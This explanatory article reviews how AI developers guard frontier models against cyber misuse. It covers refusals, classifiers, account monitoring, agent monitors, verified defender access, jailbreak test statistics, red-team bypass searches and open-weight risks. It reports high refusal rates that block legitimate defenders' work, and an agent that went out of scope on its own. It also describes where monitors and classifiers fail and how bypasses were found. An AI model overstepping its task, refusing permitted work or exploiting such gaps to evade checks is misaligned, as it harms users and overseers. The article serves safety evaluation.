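Suppose a contractor who maintains the dental clinics' computers asks a coding agent to prove that the flaw in the picture-reading program is exploitable. A criminal who wants the patient records could send an identical request. Developers can't tell the two apart from the wording, so they combine several safeguards that use different information.

The first layer is training the model to refuse requests that the developer's policy forbids. OpenAI also trains its models in simulated working environments to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers. Refusals catch openly harmful requests, but the model has to judge from the conversation, and a criminal can lie. The model can also refuse legitimate work from honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high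 refusal rates across frontier models.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that catch harmful requests and answers that the model itself lets through. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier picks out conversations about a dangerous subject, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block the response. Other classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If these classifiers predict harmful text, the system holds the text back until a second check clears it.

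Fable 5 also screens activations first and leaves the final decision to a second classifier, according to SC Media. Flagged requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model, and the user is told. This is less annoying than a refusal, but testers have to attack the fallback model too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the later Fable 5.1, reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model.

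Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude Fable 5*, a review by the security firm CovertSwarm, objects that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". According to paddo, Anthropic's own figures show that the cyber safeguards also hurt performance on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, lowering Fable 5.1's TerminalBench score by 5.1 points.

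Classifiers flag many innocent people because attacks are rare. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is an attack and the classifiers flag 4% of all sessions. Even if they catch every attack, only 1 in 400 flagged sessions is an attack. A developer can't ban everyone the classifiers flag, so it needs evidence from more than one conversation.

Account-level signals supply some of that evidence. They are meant to catch people who split an attack into harmless-looking steps or repeatedly try to get past the other layers. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it, make the model refuse more requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. A researcher who routinely builds exploit chains can look much like an attacker, and OpenAI concedes that enforcement by account is "a coarse tool". Monitoring accounts can also reduce customers' privacy. For example,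 Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Another safeguard is meant to catch an agent that goes out of scope on its own, as in the Hugging Face incident, even if its user means no harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors all customer use of Astra with tools. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be over before the monitor reacts. It also can't automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface (API), because they carry nothing that links them into one conversation. The main drawback for legitimate users is interruption. OpenAI warned that the checks might stop long-running tasks, including some that don't appear related to security.

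### Verified access for defenders

The contractor's best way past these obstacles is to prove who they are. OpenAI's programme for this is Trusted Access for Cyber, also known as Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers: Daybreak Blue, which offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specially for security research, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

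The table shows the share of requests that each version completed. The figures come from OpenAI's August announcement and the Astra system card. The advanced requests include building exploit chains and bypassing login checks.

| Type of request | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
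| Red-teaming (attacking a system to test its defences) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not given | 3.5% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed every request to find, analyse or patch a vulnerability. The tier therefore allows most of a defender's work but blocks almost all advanced requests. In Daybreak Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor.

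With verified access, the risk depends more on who is using the account than on what they request. A thief who takes over an approved account gets its privileges, which is why OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Vetting also leaves some people out. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A large security company can easily show that ability, but a contractor for a few dental clinics probably can't.

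Small organisations may be able to get the results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a list of flaws or suggested patches, so the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. OpenAI similarly lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers, and says that access stays with the firm.

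This removes much, but not all, of the risk. Anthropic intends its scanner for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code. A precise description of an unfixed flaw is useful to attackers too.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate means

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59.0% for Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The 95% confidence intervals (88.4–94.4% for Astra and 53.9–64.1% for Sol) are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

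The 8.5% result comes from testing Astra alone under deliberate attack, without the product's classifiers and other safeguards. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts with instructions to get past its GPT models, so the prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic. The result therefore doesn't show what share of criminals who try Astra will succeed, or what share of its cyber answers are harmful.

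The size of the improvement is also uncertain. OpenAI says it expected lower scores from the older models because the prompts were designed to defeat them. An attacker model that had practised against Astra might find prompts on which Astra does worse.

Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had also used to produce training data. The other half came from an attacker model it had kept out of training, to test whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The published table combines the halves, but even if every failure was in the unfamiliar half, Astra would have refused 83% of those prompts (100% − 2 × 8.5%). That is well above Sol's overall score, so the improvement is very unlikely to come only from familiar prompts.

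A single refusal rate also doesn't show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915^10). If the developer closed the account after three attempts, the chance would fall to 23%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some prompts work repeatedly and others never do. OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which an attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

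The other layers reduce the risk further. If classifiers stop nine in ten of the model's harmful answers, the chance of getting one falls to 0.85% per attempt and about 8% over ten attempts. This assumes that the layers fail independently, but a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifiers. Testers therefore have to measure the whole system rather than multiply the scores of its parts.

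A useful report gives both the share of harmful requests a model allows and the share of harmless requests it refuses, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on a test of harmful requests alone. OpenAI notes that some high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. SecureBio reported both measures for biology. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol.

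### Attacking the whole product

Testers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being adapted to each one. One person can find such a jailbreak and share it with thousands of others.

OpenAI grades a safeguard bypass in two steps. Testers first count the kinds of forbidden request it unlocks. They then run ExploitBench through it to measure how much of the model's hacking skill remains, because a bypass that badly impairs the model is of little use to an attacker. For Astra, four private firms attacked the safeguards with more information than customers get, such as which safeguard layer had blocked an attempt. They found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria.

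Bypasses reported for earlier models produced no qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's own automated search found new bypasses that produced help with exploit development. The search had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of it used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing that Astra needed. OpenAI has added countermeasures and continues to test them.

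When testers find no jailbreak, the result is more convincing if they searched hard. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, and outsiders found none in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner tried 30 publicly known techniques on single harmful requests, and none worked. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic concluded in the system card, as quoted by SC Media, that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

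Later in June, the US government began requiring a licence to supply Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide because it couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. The models returned by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases.

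The 1,000 hours were a serious effort for a product test, but a thousand curious users can match that in an evening by spending an hour each. The 99% figure covers only one known technique. It shows that Anthropic fixed that weakness, but it doesn't measure how many others remain.

### From a rating to a release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and expanded its tests of the safeguards.

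Over the following weeks, OpenAI delayed Astra's release and parts of its development. OpenAI also made a separate decision to pause frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which affected Astra too. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

Astra came out on 3 September, with the full safeguards in place for ordinary customers. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the limits also block some legitimate work on finding and fixing flaws. OpenAI had accepted this, saying it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

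A model rated Critical can still be released because the rating describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, while the release decision depends on what people can get the product to do. OpenAI's leaders approved the release after an internal review of a confidential report about the safeguards.

The published evidence shows that misusing Astra is much harder than misusing Sol. It doesn't show that a skilled and patient attacker would fail, since OpenAI's own search had just found new bypasses. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on OpenAI noticing a successful attacker in time. Testing this would mean giving a red team a working bypass and measuring how long the team could use it before OpenAI stopped them. None of the published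 tests of Astra's safeguards described here measures this.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026 and restricted the whole model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing. The programme began with about 50 partners, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

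Withholding a model from the public is safer when its safeguards are not ready, because the developer has to vet a few organisations instead of resisting attacks from the whole public. Withholding the model also gave the partners time to repair software before others had similar tools. But everyone else was unable to use it for ordinary programming and science, and defenders outside the programme had to wait. The delay helps less if a rival soon catches up, as Sol did on ExploitBench.

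Anthropic's June release replaced this arrangement with a public product and a restricted one, and OpenAI later did much the same with Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split of a single model, with Fable open to all and Mythos open to organisations that apply through a verification programme. Both companies now rely on classifiers and refusals for the public and on vetting for defenders.

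### When users hold the weights

None of these measures works for long once a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can run the model without classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. They have no account for the developer to close, and the developer can't withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

In the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and AISI, the strongest American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with K3's 17. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above the 24% of GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model. The American models ran unauthorised code on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did so on none.

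These scores measure capability, not how much help an ordinary user could get from each model. CAISI notes that the public versions of the American models have the safeguards that the testers switched off, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal with a standard account might therefore get more help from K3 than from a more capable American model that refuses.

For an open-weight model, the test with safeguards off is also the test of the product. Testers should also retrain the model as a malicious user might, which Meta did not do for Code World Model. They need to finish before the weights are published, because publication can't be undone. CAISI and AISI published their preliminary findings on K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released them.

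Open weights help defenders as well as criminals because no one controls who uses them or how. The clinics' contractor could use K3 without applying for access or running into a filter. A foreign government also could not cut off access overnight, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one of several hedges for countries without a frontier developer.

### Outside checks on the developer's verdict

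OpenAI defined Critical, ran most of the tests, decided what counts as a serious jailbreak and judged its own safeguards sufficient. The usual objection to self-assessment therefore applies to the safeguards as well as the rating.

The objection has less force against Astra's capability rating. A company that wants to sell a model has little to gain from a rating that delays its release and restricts its use. This argument isn't conclusive, because Woodward and Rogoyski see warnings about dangerous models as one way that developers who need investment get publicity. But AISI's Zero Energy results have since supported the rating.

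The claim that the safeguards are sufficient has had less independent scrutiny. The four firms that tested the safeguards by attacking them had worked with OpenAI before and used its criteria, and the full safeguards report is confidential. Most of the public evidence appeared on the day of release, too late for outsiders to challenge the decision to release Astra. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to its own, and no outside evaluator had a vote on the decision.

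Government testers at AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards, The Decoder reports. One such finding disproves a claim that safeguards can't be broken, which no number of failed attempts could prove. Outside testing is therefore most useful when testers choose their own methods and are allowed to publish what they break.

Outsiders still depend on developers for access to closed models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have supplied access and tokens. METR assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement. Testers can't assess a closed product's internal safeguards without the developer's help, and a developer that dislikes a report could offer less access next time.

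Governments can overrule a developer, as the US did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the US order came after release and cut off defenders in allied countries without warning. An outside review before release would do less damage. The reviewers would need the exact configuration that customers will get, including any fallback model, and enough time to repeat their attacks after each fix. They could then publish how long they tested, what access they had and which bypasses still worked on the day of the decision.
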